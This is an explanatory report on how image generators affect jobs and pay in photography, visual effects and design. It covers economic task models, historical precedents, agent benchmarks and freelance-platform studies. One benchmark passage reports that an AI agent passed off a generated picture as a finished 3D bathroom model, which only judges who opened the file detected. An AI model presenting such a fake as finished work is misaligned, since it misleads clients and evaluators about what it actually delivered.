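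Headcounts and output can also rise while some artists are worse off. If beginners enter the trade, the number of working photographers goes up, even if the average photographer earns less. Similarly, a studio may deliver more shots every year with a shrinking staff.

The claim that image generators let more people make pictures is probably the easiest to confirm and the least informative about jobs. Someone who generates a picture for a birthday card almost certainly wouldn't have hired an illustrator, but a publisher who generates a book cover might well have. The number of generated pictures is therefore a poor measure of lost work unless one also knows what the people who made them would otherwise have done.

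The claims can all be true at the same time, for different workers or in different years. In a form that evidence can support or contradict, they are:

| Claim | Who makes it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | Barron and colleagues for visual effects; developers of image generators for photographers and designers | Paid hours or commissions fall for tasks the software can do, compared with similar tasks it cannot do | Hours and commissions hold up where clients and studios use the software most |
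| More rivals | Ruta and colleagues | More people compete for each commission, and fees fall, most of all for beginners | Few newcomers find paying clients, or beginners' earnings keep pace with those of others |
| Higher output and better work | Lundin and colleagues | Each artist delivers more, clients order enough extra to keep as many artists in work, and artists spend more time on demanding tasks | Each artist delivers more, but clients need fewer artists |
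| Wider access | Developers of image generators | People who never paid for pictures account for most of the new ones | Generated pictures mainly replace ones that clients used to commission or license |

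## What economics predicts when image work gets cheaper

Because software makes pictures cheaper to produce, some researchers expect artists to lose work and others expect them to produce more. Economists can calculate how many hours of work artists would have for any given rise in orders, but hardly anyone has measured how much orders for photographs and visual effects rise when prices fall.

### Tasks and prices

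Most economists who study automation now use some version of the task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat a product as the result of many tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that the employer compares the cost of a worker and a machine for each task and picks the cheaper one. One task can't replace another, so welding a car's frame doesn't make up for leaving out the brakes.

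Once software can trace the actors in an effects shot more cheaply than a roto artist can, the studio uses the software and needs fewer hours of human work per shot. This is the displacement effect. But the client also pays less per shot and may order more of them, and each extra shot still needs people for the tasks the software can't do. New tasks may also appear, such as correcting automatic outlines or photographing a hotel lobby to make a 3D scene with Gaussian splatting. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this creation of new tasks the reinstatement effect.

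Because all three forces can operate at once, Liu et al. (2025) call the net effect of labour-saving technology on labour demand ambiguous. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox, the observation from 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox favours an occupation only if demand for its output responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. Either condition can fail when software automates image work.

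### A formula for artists' hours

Algebra shows how strong the response has to be. Suppose an image takes one unit of an artist's labour and costs 1. If software takes over a share s of that labour and costs m to run, the artist's labour per image falls to 1 − s. If the price follows the cost, it becomes 1 − s + m.

Price elasticity of demand, written e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, clients now order (1 − s + m)⁻ᵉ times as many images as before. Multiplying that by the labour in each image gives total employment L, as a fraction of the old level:

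L = (1 − s) × (1 − s + m)⁻ᵉ

If software removes 40 percent of the labour and costs a tenth as much as the artist used to (s = 0.4, m = 0.1), the price of an image falls from 1 to 0.7. At an elasticity of 0.5, clients order about 20 percent more images and employment drops to 72 percent of its old level. At an elasticity of 1, they order 43 percent more and employment drops to 86 percent. Of these three cases, employment rises only at an elasticity of 2, where orders roughly double and employment reaches 122 percent of its old level.

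In the middle case, where the elasticity is 1, clients spend as much on images as before. A seventh of that money now goes to software, so artists lose a seventh of their hours.

Alex Imas and a co-author (2026) argue in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that automation leads firms to hire when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and to lay people off when it is below 1. In their example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in all, the firm fires nine people. If the lower price raises sales enough, it hires. The threshold of 1 is right if the machine costs nothing. If the machine costs something, the threshold rises to ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − s + m), which is 1.43 in the example above.

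When software is expensive, demand must respond much more strongly to price to keep employment from falling. If the program in the example cost 0.35 instead of 0.1, the price would fall by only 5 percent, and employment would drop to 0.66 of its original level even at an elasticity of 2. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as "so-so automation", in which the employer saves a little, the worker loses the task, and the price hardly changes.

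### Cheaper computing, and pictures nobody commissions

Render denoising reduces the computing an image needs but not the artist's labour. If an image takes 1 unit of labour and 0.25 of computing, and the denoiser cuts the computing to 0.05, the cost falls from 1.25 to 1.05. At an elasticity of 1, orders rise to 1.19 times their old level, and employment rises by the same proportion because each image still needs as much labour. In this model, a tool that saves only computing can't reduce artists' work at any elasticity. The gain is smaller when studios use the saved computing to make better-looking frames, as some did with machine-learning denoisers, because the price then falls by less.

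The formula does not apply when clients generate images themselves, because it assumes that every image still needs some of an artist's labour. A shop that generates its own catalogue images buys none. Setting s to 1 gives zero employment at any elasticity, but that result holds only for the commissions artists have lost, not for the trade as a whole.

A rough method is to count these losses separately. If clients take a share g of all commissions in-house, employment in the trade is (1 − g) × L. In the most favourable example, where L is 1.22, the gain disappears once clients take 18 percent of commissions in-house. The size of g depends on how the artist's fee compares with the client's own time, subscription and risk of getting a poor picture, which is a different comparison from the one in the formula for L. Artists who use software to lower their fees will keep some of these clients,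 but it is hard to lower a fee to the price of a subscription.

| What the software does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 40% of the artist's hours, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Saves 40% of the artist's hours, at a cost of 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Cuts computing from 0.25 to 0.05 and saves no artist's hours | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| Lets the client make the picture | 0 for that commission | 0 for that commission | 0 for that commission |

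### How strongly clients respond to price

The costs in these examples are made up. The elasticity is the number that matters most, and there don't seem to be any published estimates of it for photography or visual effects. The closest evidence comes from anime drawings. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied a Chinese platform where customers commission artists. In October 2022 hackers leaked an image generator that specialised in anime, and it spread quickly in China. The researchers compared commissions for full-body character drawings, which the generator could imitate, with commissions for wallpapers, which they thought it could not.

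Relative to wallpapers, the log of the average price fell by 0.643 and the log of the number of orders rose by 1.21, which gives an elasticity of about 1.9 (1.21/0.643). If we put that value in the formula and keep s and m the same, employment would rise to 1.18.

Zhang and colleagues report these changes as a 64 percent fall in price and a 121 percent rise in orders, but those figures are changes in logarithms, which approximate percentages only when the changes are small. Converted to percentages, the price fell by 47 percent, orders rose to about 3.4 times their old number, and revenue grew by 76 percent. Reading the reported figures as ordinary percentages would imply that revenue fell by a fifth, whereas the researchers found that it grew.

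The 1.9 figure is not a reliable estimate of the elasticity for images in general. The price in the data is the lower end of the budget the customer posted, which may differ from what the artist received. The average price can also fall without any artist charging less, if many customers with small budgets arrive at once. That influx would both lower the average and add orders, so the ratio between the two changes wouldn't measure a response to price. The estimate also relies on a single comparison category, so anything else that affected wallpapers or character drawings that winter could distort it.

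Nearly all of the fall in price was in orders for personal use. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.99 for those orders and by 0.10 for commercial ones. The estimate therefore mainly reflects fans who want a picture of a favourite character, and we can infer little from it about advertisers or publishers.

How much demand grows when prices fall probably differs a great deal from one kind of image work to another. A couple won't order three times as many wedding albums because albums are cheaper, but an online furniture shop might well photograph each chair from eight angles instead of two. If effects made up a fifth of a film's budget, a 30 percent cut in their price would make the film only 6 percent cheaper, which is unlikely to lead to many more films. A high elasticity in visual effects would therefore have to come from studios ordering more effects per film, for instance by building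 a street digitally instead of flying a crew to it.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the price falls with the cost. If a studio instead keeps the saving as profit, its clients have no reason to order more, and employment falls to 60 percent of its original level whatever the elasticity. A self-employed photographer who keeps the saving earns the same money, less the cost of the software, for 60 percent of the hours, at least until competitors start to undercut the old fee.

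Those competitors may be new to the trade. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a tool can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. If it does the routine part of a job, the remaining work calls for more expertise, fewer people qualify, and pay tends to rise. If it lowers the expertise the job requires, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. Ruta and colleagues expect the second case, warning that novices will face more competition because of style-transfer software.

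If new entrants drive hourly pay down by a fifth in the original example, the price falls to 0.58. At an elasticity of 1, artists then work 1.03 times as many hours as before the software arrived, but their combined earnings fall to 0.83 of what they were. New entrants also divide the work among more people. Goldberg (2026) estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* that the number of active artists rose by 47 percent on a stock-image marketplace that began accepting generated pictures. If that happened in the most favourable case above, where total work grows to 1.22, the average artist would have about a sixth less work than before.

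Rising standards reduce job losses among artists. If clients come to expect more polished images, and artists use all the hours the software saves for polishing, each image takes as much labour as before and costs slightly more. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment is 95% of its earlier level instead of 72%.

Imas and a co-author describe the O-ring model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the whole. When software takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If software takes over two of a job's five equal tasks, each of the remaining three gets five thirds of its old time. If quality grows in proportion to time, their combined contribution is multiplied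 by (5/3)³, or about 4.6. Output would rise even if the software did its two tasks only about half as well as the worker did.

That assumption about time is generous, since a photographer who spends two thirds longer on the lighting won't make it two thirds better. The more useful lesson is that people whose jobs combine many tasks are safer, because they are still needed for the rest when one is automated. Automating the last task in a job eliminates the job, and employers have more reason to pay for that because it also saves them the salary. By this reasoning, a roto artist who traces outlines all day is in more danger than a photographer who also plans shoots, lights them, directs people and finds clients. But that variety doesn't protect the photographer from a client who wants only the picture and can drop all of those tasks at once.

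The formula also ignores the time adjustment takes. It compares the situation before the software with the situation after everyone has adjusted, which Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of task models. In most such models, a displaced worker moves straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. In reality, people spend months unemployed, lack the skills employers now want, or refuse a lower wage for as long as they can. An artist who leaves the trade during the adjustment does not benefit if orders recover five years later.

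### Cash machines and looms

Lundin and colleagues mentioned cash machines as a case in which automation brought both efficiency and jobs. The figures behind that claim come from Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in the average urban branch of a US bank from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Together, these figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent, though Bessen found no fall nationally. Looser legal limits on where banks could open branches also contributed to the growth in branches.

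Figures from after 2004 show a large decline in teller jobs. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, an official count, puts the number of tellers at 607,960. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 339,200 for 2025, a drop of 44 percent, and expects a further 13 percent decline by 2035. Much of the fall came in the 2010s. *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the US Federal Reserve's data service, shows a fall from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016. Its totals are lower because it counts only full-time tellers.

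The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, reports that branch closures rose sharply once mobile and online banking became common and depositors no longer needed a bank nearby. The Bureau also expects better cash machines and video kiosks to keep reducing the number of tellers per branch. Cash machines had the same effect in the 1990s, but banks were opening branches then and are closing them now.

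The cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks, much as automatic rotoscoping does for a compositing department, and banks put the saving into opening more branches. The banking app let customers skip the teller, which is closer to what an image generator does for a shopkeeper. Customers don't pay a fee for each visit to a teller, so the growth in branches doesn't show how much demand for pictures would rise if prices fell. But the comparison does weaken the use of cash machines as reassurance, because it shows that a trade can adapt to one technology for decades and then lose work quickly to the next.

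Weaving is a stronger case for the optimists. According to Bessen, power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. With only 2 percent of the labour left in each yard, output had to rise more than fiftyfold for the number of weavers to grow. Demand could rise that much because many people owned very little cloth. But the count of factory jobs leaves out the people who had woven by hand at home, and factory wages stagnated for decades before they rose sharply.

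Bessen's evidence on graphic designers is closer to image work. Desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of designers. But the typical designer's pay barely changed in thirty years, while pay for the top tenth rose substantially. He blames constantly changing tools, which designers had to learn on their own.

### Earlier changes in picture-making

Developers of image generators often cite photography as a precedent. From the 1840s, it made portraits affordable to people who could never have paid a painter, and the number of portraits grew enormously. Most of the new work went to photographers. Some miniature painters became photographers, but many others lost their customers. The size of the loss is uncertain because historians have no price and employment series for portrait painters as good as the one for bank tellers. Still, the case shows that highly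 elastic demand for portraits doesn't help portrait painters if other people make the cheap portraits.

Digital cameras brought all three kinds of saving at once. They removed the cost of film and developing, a saving that didn't reduce the photographer's labour. They shortened the work, since photographers could check pictures on the spot. They also made it easier for clients to take acceptable pictures without a photographer. Employment figures from those years combine these effects, so they offer little guidance on a tool that mainly helps clients do without a photographer.

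Stock photography, in which a website licenses existing pictures to many buyers, is the closest precedent for image generation, because in both cases the client gets a picture without commissioning one. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) reports that many online publications had already moved from freelance artists to stock pictures and embedded social-media posts before image generators arrived. Stock sites usually pay the creator 15 to 40 percent of each licence. On a ten-dollar licence that is $1.50 to $4, so a photographer who loses a $300 commission has to sell between 75 and 200 licences to make up for it. Most pictures can't sell that many, though a popular one can. Publications could therefore run many more photographs while paying for far fewer hours of photography.

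## Tests of whether AI can do commissioned image work

A client can replace an artist with software only if the software delivers something the client would have paid for. The most direct test is to give the software a job that a freelancer has already been paid to do and compare the results. Other experiments test something narrower, such as whether viewers can tell a generated picture from a photograph, or whether AI helps an advertisement get more clicks.

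### Jobs that freelancers had already done

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI can do commissioned work. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and bought projects the freelancers had already finished, for $41 each on average. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Each consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

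The researchers then gave the briefs and files to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and use tools such as image generators without a person guiding each step. Three trained judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

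The judges knew which work came from the agent, and their training covered typical AI faults such as unreadable text in pictures. That may have made them stricter than a client. But they spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, and may have missed faults that a client would find when using the files.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the agents' work failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents improve. More reassuringly, they rechecked every pass, and two of the researchers found no wrongly failed project in a random sample of 50.

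When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. The freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six, or about $290 each, less than half the average price of $633. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

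Better models account for only part of the rise up to mid-2026, because the testers also gave the agents more resources. In the first round, an agent's work cost $2.34 per project on average. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D program Blender. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. An agent that used the full $150 on a $200 job would save the client only a quarter of the price, though most projects cost less than the limit.

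### Image jobs in the index

About half of the projects are image or design work. According to Neurohive's article *Remote Labor Index*, 13 percent are video and animation, 12 percent 3D modelling, 11 percent graphic design, 7 percent architecture and 6 percent product design. Illustration, logos and interior design add a few more.

Mazeika and colleagues left out photography because a photographer has to be physically present. The index therefore covers more of the work of designers and effects artists than of photographers, although some projects compete with product photography. One brief, for example, is for photorealistic pictures of a ring in rose and yellow gold.

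Anthropic does not break the 41.3 percent down by type of work, so the pass rate for image and design work could be anywhere between 0 and 84 percent. The five image and design categories above contain about 118 projects and the remaining ones about 122, so all 99 passes could be outside the five or all could be inside them.

In earlier rounds, in 2025, agents' few passes were mostly in sound and image work, including advertisements and logos. One agent, Manus, passed with two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements for a website's sale. The client had supplied the pictures of the dishes, so Manus did the work of a graphic designer but not of whoever made those pictures.

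Most of the work failed for simpler reasons. Judges found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' deliveries, missing parts in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes.

By mid-2026 the faults were subtler. The Center for AI Safety shows Fable 5's work on three visual projects, none of which a client would have accepted as finished. One was the engagement ring, which the client wanted remodelled with a different cut of stone. The agent's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The others were a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

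OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the same bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without any surface detail. The picture might have satisfied a client who only wanted an attractive bathroom, but this client wanted to see the room in the plans. The case also shows why the Center still pays human judges, since a judge has to open the 3D file to spot the fake. The Center's AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent.

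The Center found that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but they still cannot do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that a high score on tests like this would not show that AI can do all the work of a profession, because the tasks are well defined and come with nearly everything needed to do them. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since given models tasks from its own work, including graphic design, and judged the results by the standard it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A month later, Hong (2026),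 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard.

These findings are consistent with a pass rate of 41.3 percent. To replace an employee, software must handle the whole range of that person's work, including finding out what each job requires. Self-employed artists sell individual pieces, such as a logo, and the client needs only one acceptable result, so a model that passes only some projects threatens them sooner than it threatens employees.

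### Telling generated pictures from photographs

Many experiments have tested whether viewers can spot a generated picture. *Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used pictures from the generator Midjourney V5, and participants misjudged 38.7 percent of the pictures they saw. They judged 67.5 percent of pictures of groups correctly but only 50.8 percent of pictures of objects, about the same as guessing. They recognised only 38 percent of the generated pictures of objects as generated, but there were only ten of these, so a few very convincing ones could account for the result.

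The researchers removed pictures that were obviously AI-generated, because people who use these programs choose the best of several attempts. A shop would do the same, so the test resembles commercial use more closely than one with unselected pictures would.

A much larger test gave almost the same average. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in Microsoft's online quiz and were right 62 percent of the time.

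Newer experiments disagree on how well people can identify AI-generated images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each between August 2025 and January 2026. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both much newer than Midjourney V5, yet participants were right 85.2 percent of the time. But Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 participants were right only 54 percent of the time.

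The choice of pictures explains much of the gap, because Pavão deliberately collected difficult ones. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76 percent of generated pictures on average, but the rate for single pictures ranged from 32 to 99 percent. Researchers can therefore get an average close to guessing or close to perfect, depending on which pictures they choose, so the averages from 2023 and 2026 can't show whether generators have improved faster than viewers. The portraits in Kim and Kim's experiment date from July 2025, and newer generators have appeared since.

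People's ability to spot AI-generated portraits also varies with age. Among people who took Kim and Kim's test on a phone, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, so a typical 60-year-old would score about 24 points below a typical 20-year-old. The difference between image generators was smaller. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports 80.4 percent accuracy on ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9 percent on Imagen 3's.

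The evidence from 2026 is stronger for video. In *DF26* (2026), viewers labelled 25.2 percent of the clips from the most convincing generator as fake, and 24.0 percent of the real footage, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. The generator made each clip from the first frame of a real video, which means someone had already filmed the place and the people. This suggests that visual-effects software can continue a shot convincingly, which is easier than inventing one that fits the rest of a film.

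Viewers also distrust genuine photographs. Lu and colleagues' participants mistook a third of the real pictures for fakes. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that about 70 percent of people who had judged everyday scenes said they would lean towards calling a picture AI-generated when they couldn't decide, as did 89 percent of those who had judged more unusual scenes. This is a problem for photographers who hope to sell authenticity, because customers may not recognise it without a label or a reason to trust the seller.

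### Clicks on advertisements

Advertisers care more about whether viewers respond to a picture than whether they can tell it was generated. *AdSEE* (2023) used AI to restyle the faces in 250 advertising pictures and ran the old and new versions at the same time in QQ Browser, a Chinese web browser. The restyled pictures had a significantly higher click rate. The browser's recommendation software, which influences who sees what, also showed them more often, so the two versions may have reached somewhat different people. The experiment shows what AI retouching can add to an existing picture, but it didn't test whether an advertiser could have done without the original.

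A later experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), compared advertisements made by pairs of people with those made by a person working with an AI agent. The AI teams wrote better text, which raised the click rate by about 1 percent, or one extra click for an advertisement that gets 100 clicks per 10,000 viewers. The pictures added almost nothing to the click rate, and the overall difference between the two kinds of team was too small to distinguish from zero.

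*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) reports a trial of 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, run in 400 campaigns, each in a different area. People working with an AI agent made 1,152 of the advertisements.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* also found that people's ratings of how likely they would be to click on an advertisement did not predict its actual click rate. Surveys of whether people prefer a photographer's picture or an AI picture may therefore reveal little about which would sell more.

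If pictures make so little difference to clicks, an advertiser who counts only clicks has a reason to buy the cheapest one. That would hurt photographers even if AI pictures never did better than theirs. But neither experiment compared a professional shoot with generated pictures, and a customer who clicks on a picture of a chair may not buy the chair, or may return it because it looks different in the living room.

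### Artists who use the software themselves

The Remote Labor Index measures what AI agents can do alone. That is the right measure for a client who doesn't want to hire an artist, but it misses the time an artist could save by using the same agent. An empty file and a 3D model of a ring that only needs new prongs both count as failures, yet an artist might repair the model in much less time than it would take to build one.

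If agents completed 41 percent of a set of equally long projects, and an artist could repair half of the rest in a quarter of the usual time, clients would need only 37 percent of the original hours. They would need 59 percent if every failed project had to be redone from scratch. The repair figures are invented, but the example shows how much the amount of paid work depends on how often and how quickly artists can repair failed projects, which the index does not measure.

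To measure how AI affects the speed and quality of professional image work, researchers would need to give the same shots to a group of working retouchers or compositors, let a randomly chosen half use the software, and record everyone's hours. Clients who didn't know who had used it would then judge the results. The teamwork experiments on X are similar, but their participants made simple advertisements in a lab study. The speed gains that studios report for render denoising are mostly reductions in computing time, not in artists' hours.

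### What clients want besides a good picture

Most commissions include a conversation with the client, but Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that depends on one from the index and told the agents not to ask questions. A portrait customer who dislikes the first selection, or an art director who wants the same room with warmer light, expects the artist to understand the complaint and change only what is wrong. The critic agent added in 2026 imitates a demanding client, but it can only check the work against the written brief, and clients often find out what they want by looking at a first version.

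A film scene needs the same jacket, scar and weather in every shot, and it may have forty shots. In the 2025 round of the index, 14.8 percent of deliveries contained inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. The perception tests can't detect such errors because viewers judge each picture or clip separately.

The tests also don't cover legal clearance. An advertiser needs permission from the people in a picture and has to know that nobody else owns the design it shows. For the index, researchers replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. The judges decided whether the work met the brief and looked professional, so an agent could pass with a picture that an advertiser's lawyer would reject.

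Some commissions also require an accurate record of a real object or event. The ring brief was about a particular ring, so a convincing picture of a similar one would have been useless to the ring's owner. A generated image can't replace a news photograph for the same reason, however realistic it looks.

Finally, some clients may simply want a person to have made the work. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Hong and Curran in which people rated human-made art higher in artistic value than AI-made art. Image generators were much weaker then, so part of the difference may have come from the quality of the pictures. The viewers also didn't have to pay for their preference, as a client who insists on a human photographer does.

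## Records from freelance platforms and stock-image marketplaces

Freelance platforms and stock-image sites have records of what clients order, often week by week. Tests can show that software can make an acceptable logo, but not whether clients have stopped paying people for logos. Several research teams have searched these records for a fall in demand after image generators reached the public in 2022. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* explains that effects might appear there first because clients buy one small task at a time and can stop from one week to the next. AI may automate some tasks without yet replacing a whole worker, and ordinary employment statistics can miss that.

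### Difference-in-differences

The number of image jobs on a platform changes for many reasons besides AI, such as the season or an economic slowdown. To isolate AI's effect, most researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

Suppose postings for image work fall from 100 to 80 in the year after image generators appear, while postings for comparable work that the generators can't do fall from 100 to 95. The researcher assumes that image postings would also have fallen to 95 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is 80/95 − 1, or about −16 percent. Researchers usually make this calculation in logarithms, where ln(0.80) − ln(0.95) = −0.172, and convert the coefficient back to a percentage with e⁻⁰·¹⁷² − 1 = −0.158, or −15.8 percent.

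The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. If small businesses ordered fewer logos in late 2022 because borrowing had become expensive, but kept paying for data entry, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the difference to AI. They can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

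The estimate is also accurate only if AI doesn't affect the comparison group. If that group includes video work, and clients use the money they save on images to buy more videos, the gap between the groups grows and the estimate overstates the loss.

### Three studies of freelance work

For *Who Is AI Replacing* (2024), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu collected about 1.4 million job postings from a large global platform, which they do not name. An algorithm sorted the postings by the skills clients asked for. The researchers counted graphic design and 3D modelling as image work and compared them with data entry, audio services and video services. After the first of the well-known image generators opened to the public on 20 July 2022, image postings fell by 17 percent relative to the comparison group. The decline had already reached 13 percent by November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so excitement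 about ChatGPT can't explain all of it.

Three other ways of calculating the effect gave falls of 10, 12 and 16 percent, and the smallest was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The analysis also covers only five types of work, too few for standard measures of statistical uncertainty to be reliable.

Demirci and colleagues kept the 17 percent figure in the version that *Management Science* published in 2025. An article from Imperial College London, where one of them works, gives 13 percent, which matches their estimate for the months before ChatGPT. Later researchers tend to cite the result without its uncertainty. For example, *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of how companies replace labour with AI, includes it among "large declines in job postings" for writing, coding and image creation.

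Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork. They compared freelancers who offer design, image editing or art with freelancers in occupations that image generators hardly affect. After OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the image group got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less on the platform, both statistically significant changes.

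The 2.1 percent probably understates the loss. The average freelancer in the study started a job only once every two or three months, so most months have no jobs, and zero has no logarithm. The researchers instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but gives misleading percentages near zero. This method gives a 2 percent fall in jobs for writers, but a writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level. The figures for image freelancers probably understate the loss in the same way.

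Among image freelancers, those who had earned more on Upwork before the generators appeared lost more afterwards. Ruta and colleagues had expected novices to be the ones at risk. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI, or that the better ones kept their prices up when a cheap substitute appeared. They couldn't test either explanation because they didn't know which freelancers used AI.

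Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found almost no change in image work. Their main subject is language models, and they estimate that postings for work close to what ChatGPT does fell by about a fifth. In an appendix, they compare image-related jobs with jobs that have little to do with language models between July and November 2022. They estimate that postings for image-related jobs fell by 0.2 percent (coefficient −0.0021, standard error 0.0402), but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 8 percent.

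The number of bids, the amount clients paid and the number of bids per job didn't change significantly either. The estimate for payments is much less precise than the one for postings. Its coefficient is −0.150 with a standard error of 0.139, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about a third to a rise of 13 percent. The lack of a significant effect on payments is therefore weak evidence that artists' income held up.

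Liu and colleagues also calculated the change after the release of ChatGPT, using data up to August 2023. Image postings fell by 5 percent, which again is not significant. But image generators were already public in the last months before ChatGPT's release, so this comparison would miss any loss that had happened by then.

| Study | Records | Image work | Comparison group | Result for image work |
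|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed global platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | Graphic design and 3D modelling | Data entry, audio and video services | 17% fewer postings |
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Freelancers offering design, image editing or art | Freelancers in less affected occupations | 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings per month |
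| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed leading platform, September 2021 to August 2023 | Jobs with any image-related skill | Jobs little related to language models | No significant change in postings, bids or payments |

### Why the estimates disagree

The widest gap, between the estimates of Demirci and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, probably isn't due to a difference in platforms. Neither team names its platform, but they may well have used the same one, since one team counted 2,712 different skill labels and the other 2,719 over nearly the same two years. The dates don't explain the gap either, because both teams give an estimate for the months between the first image generators and ChatGPT, and one is −13 percent while the other is −0.2 percent.

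The studies define image work differently. Liu and colleagues count a job as image-related if the client listed any skill connected with pictures. That could include building a website with a few banners, and an image generator does little to reduce demand for websites. Graphic design and 3D modelling are more purely visual, so a real loss of work would be easier to see there.

How Demirci and colleagues average their data also matters a great deal. They take the logarithm of the number of postings for each type of work, in each of 61 countries, in each week, and give all these combinations equal weight. A country with two design postings a week therefore counts as much as a country with two hundred. Their summary statistics allow a cruder calculation in which every posting has equal weight. Before the image generators were released, image work made up 27.6 percent of all postings in the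 sample, and the comparison group 12.2 percent. Afterwards the shares were 30.2 and 13.5 percent, so the ratio between them fell by only 1 percent, from 2.27 to 2.24.

The 17 percent drop in postings may still describe the typical country fairly well, but it may be a poor guide to the total number of image jobs, which held up better in the large markets. The estimate doesn't show that designers have 17 percent less work.

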